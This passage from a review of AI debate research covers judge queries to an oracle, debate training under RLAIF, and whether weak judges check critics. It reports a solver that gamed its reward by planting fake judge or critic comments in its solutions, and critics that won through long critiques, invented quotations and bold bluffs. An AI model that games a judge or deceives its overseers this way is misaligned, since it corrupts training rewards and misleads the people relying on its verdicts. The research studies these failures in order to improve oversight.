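Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the 70B judge's result with 20 queries, which comes from only 39. Giving the 70B judge one query raised the dishonest side's wins from 6 to 28, which would be hard to explain by chance. The 8B judge's smaller rises at one and five queries could be due to chance. The dishonest side won none of the 70B judge's 39 debates with 20 queries, but that could happen even if it would win about 7 per cent of such debates in the long run, so the experiment does not show that 20 queries are better than none.

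The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main causes.

The first was a misleading answer from the oracle, which accounted for about 60 per cent of the 70B judge's new mistakes. The judge would ask about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle would answer "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

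The second cause was true but irrelevant statements. The judge would ask about something the dishonest debater had said, the oracle would confirm it, and the judge would conclude that this debater had the better case. About 80 per cent of the 8B judge's new mistakes happened this way. A fact that would be true whichever answer was right has a likelihood ratio of 1, so confirming it should not have changed the judge's mind.

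The researcher doubted that these results show a deep weakness in debate. A better-designed oracle might prevent the first kind of error, and the 70B judge already made relatively few errors of the second kind. But people also misread fact checks and put too much trust in someone who has said something true, so a more capable judge might not avoid these errors entirely.

The 70B judge also had little room to improve. It was already right in 312 of 318 debates without any queries, so checking could correct at most 6 verdicts but could make as many as 312 correct ones wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 8B judge started with 59 wrong verdicts and did not improve either. The 70B judge's high starting score suggests that the dishonest debaters were not very convincing, or that some of the wrong answers looked wrong from the start. The experiment did not include a judge who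 saw only the questions and answers, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Critics that learned to invent quotations

None of these experiments trained AI debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts determine the rewards.

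In the single-player version, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted its final answer. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

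During single-player training, the solver's rewards kept rising while its solutions became less accurate and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver had learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. In a solution to a problem about the order in which a secretary types letters, the solver wrote that the critic agreed with every step and could find no flaws. The judge accepted the wrong answer, although this version of the game had no critic.

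Debate training kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, and the solver showed none of this impersonation late in training. At their best, solvers trained by debate got 74.7 per cent of new problems right, against 72.6 per cent for those trained alone and 77.3 per cent for a solver rewarded directly for right answers. Debate raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy then stayed near that peak as training continued. Avoiding a later decline matters more than a slightly higher peak in fields with no answer key, because developers there would not know when to stop training.

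Debate worked this well only after the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

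The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded with what they call "audacious bluffs", which easily swayed the judge. It routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it used bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

Kenton and colleagues found these quotations through a partly automated reading of the debates and give no figure for how common they were. The quotations presumably misreported the solution or the question, both of which the judge had. If so, a simple text search like the one in the story experiments would have exposed them. A judge that does not compare a quotation with a text it already has is unlikely to check one against a paper it would have to find.

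The weakened judge was most accurate when an added turn let the solver reply to the critic, less accurate with only a critique, and least accurate with neither. With this rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The solver also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct in its replies, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The normal judge did not benefit from the extra turn.

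In one of these debates, the critic told the judge to look closely at a calculation but didn't name a mistake in it. The solver replied that the calculation was standard and repeated the result, and the judge correctly accepted the solution. This kind of rebuttal works because the judge can read the disputed step, which would not be possible if the critic had cited an invented medical study.

### A rule against unproved results

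Judges in this experiment could accept standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree, but they had to rule a solution incorrect if it relied on a more advanced outside result without proving it completely. This rule covered theorems, solutions to past competitions, papers and blog posts. The instructions included a warning that the solver might cite results that do not exist. Judges decided what counted as standard without being able to search for anything.

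Under this rule, the judge doesn't need to find out whether a cited theorem exists. The judge rejects any theorem given without a proof, whether it is real or invented. If the solver includes a valid proof, it doesn't matter whether the theorem has been published. The disadvantage is that the judge must reject some right answers that cite real theorems without proving them. A solver can avoid this by including a proof that the judge can follow.

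The experiment does not show how much the rule helped, because the judge's instructions contained it in both the single-player and the debate versions.

A similar rule would not work for most claims about the world. In mathematics, a proof can replace a citation, because a judge who follows the proof no longer has to trust whoever published the theorem. But argument alone cannot show that 240 volunteers took a preservative without getting headaches. A judge who rejected every claim that depended on outside observation would reject true and false claims alike, so the verdicts would carry no information about the preservative.

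The judge could adopt a weaker rule and accept a trial only if the debater supplied the full report and the original data. This would make it harder to cite a trial that never took place, but a debater could still forge the data, and genuine data can omit the headaches. The exception for well-known facts would not help much either, because a judge relies on other people to learn which facts are well known in toxicology, and two AIs are most likely to disagree about less familiar facts.

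### When a judge treats the critic as a witness

A good critique helps little if the judge does not check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes an experiment with five pairs of AI models, three on programming problems and two on visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with it. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, there was no critic and the stronger model defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for an assigned position.

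The researchers scored the judges by macro F1, averaged over right and wrong answers. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
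| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, although the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The last two pairs' gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

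In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two that did not, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statements as if they were a witness's testimony. The gpt-oss judge usually checked answers when there was no critic, but mostly stopped checking when there was one.

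Both conditions failed in the last two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Deferring to a critic could be reasonable if the critic knew much more than the judge, but these judges had nothing to gain by it. With only five pairs, the explanation is best treated as a hypothesis. It still suggests testing, before anyone relies on a debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

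Rebuttals made almost no difference in this experiment. For the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. This seems to conflict with the result for the weakened judge in the training experiment. A likely reason is that nobody had trained these critics to win, and they were free to agree. They mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, so they invented few objections for a rebuttal to expose, whereas a critic trained to bluff would invent more.

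The judges could also check criticism without outside sources. If a critic said that a program failed on a particular input, the judge could trace what the program would do with that input. A judge who is told that a cited trial does not exist would need to search a database to check.

### Citations to the open web

None of these six experiments had human judges assess debaters who could cite the open web, with false sources among the real ones. The two with human judges used a single story as the source of evidence. The other four used AI judges and did not let debaters bring in outside web pages. The COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran with human judges come closer, because they concerned real claims and gave debaters reference sources to cite.

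Researchers could test this without misleading the public by planting false pages in a saved copy of part of the web. They would then know which sources were false. Some planted pages could describe studies that never took place, some could misquote real papers, and some could repeat a single false report in different words. Debaters on both sides could cite any page, and the judge could open a limited number of links. A second group of judges would instead question a single consultant, with the same pages available.

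The researchers would need to count both how often the judge believes a false source and how often the judge rejects a genuine one because the opponent called it fake. Counting only the first kind of error would make an opponent who challenged every source look very effective.
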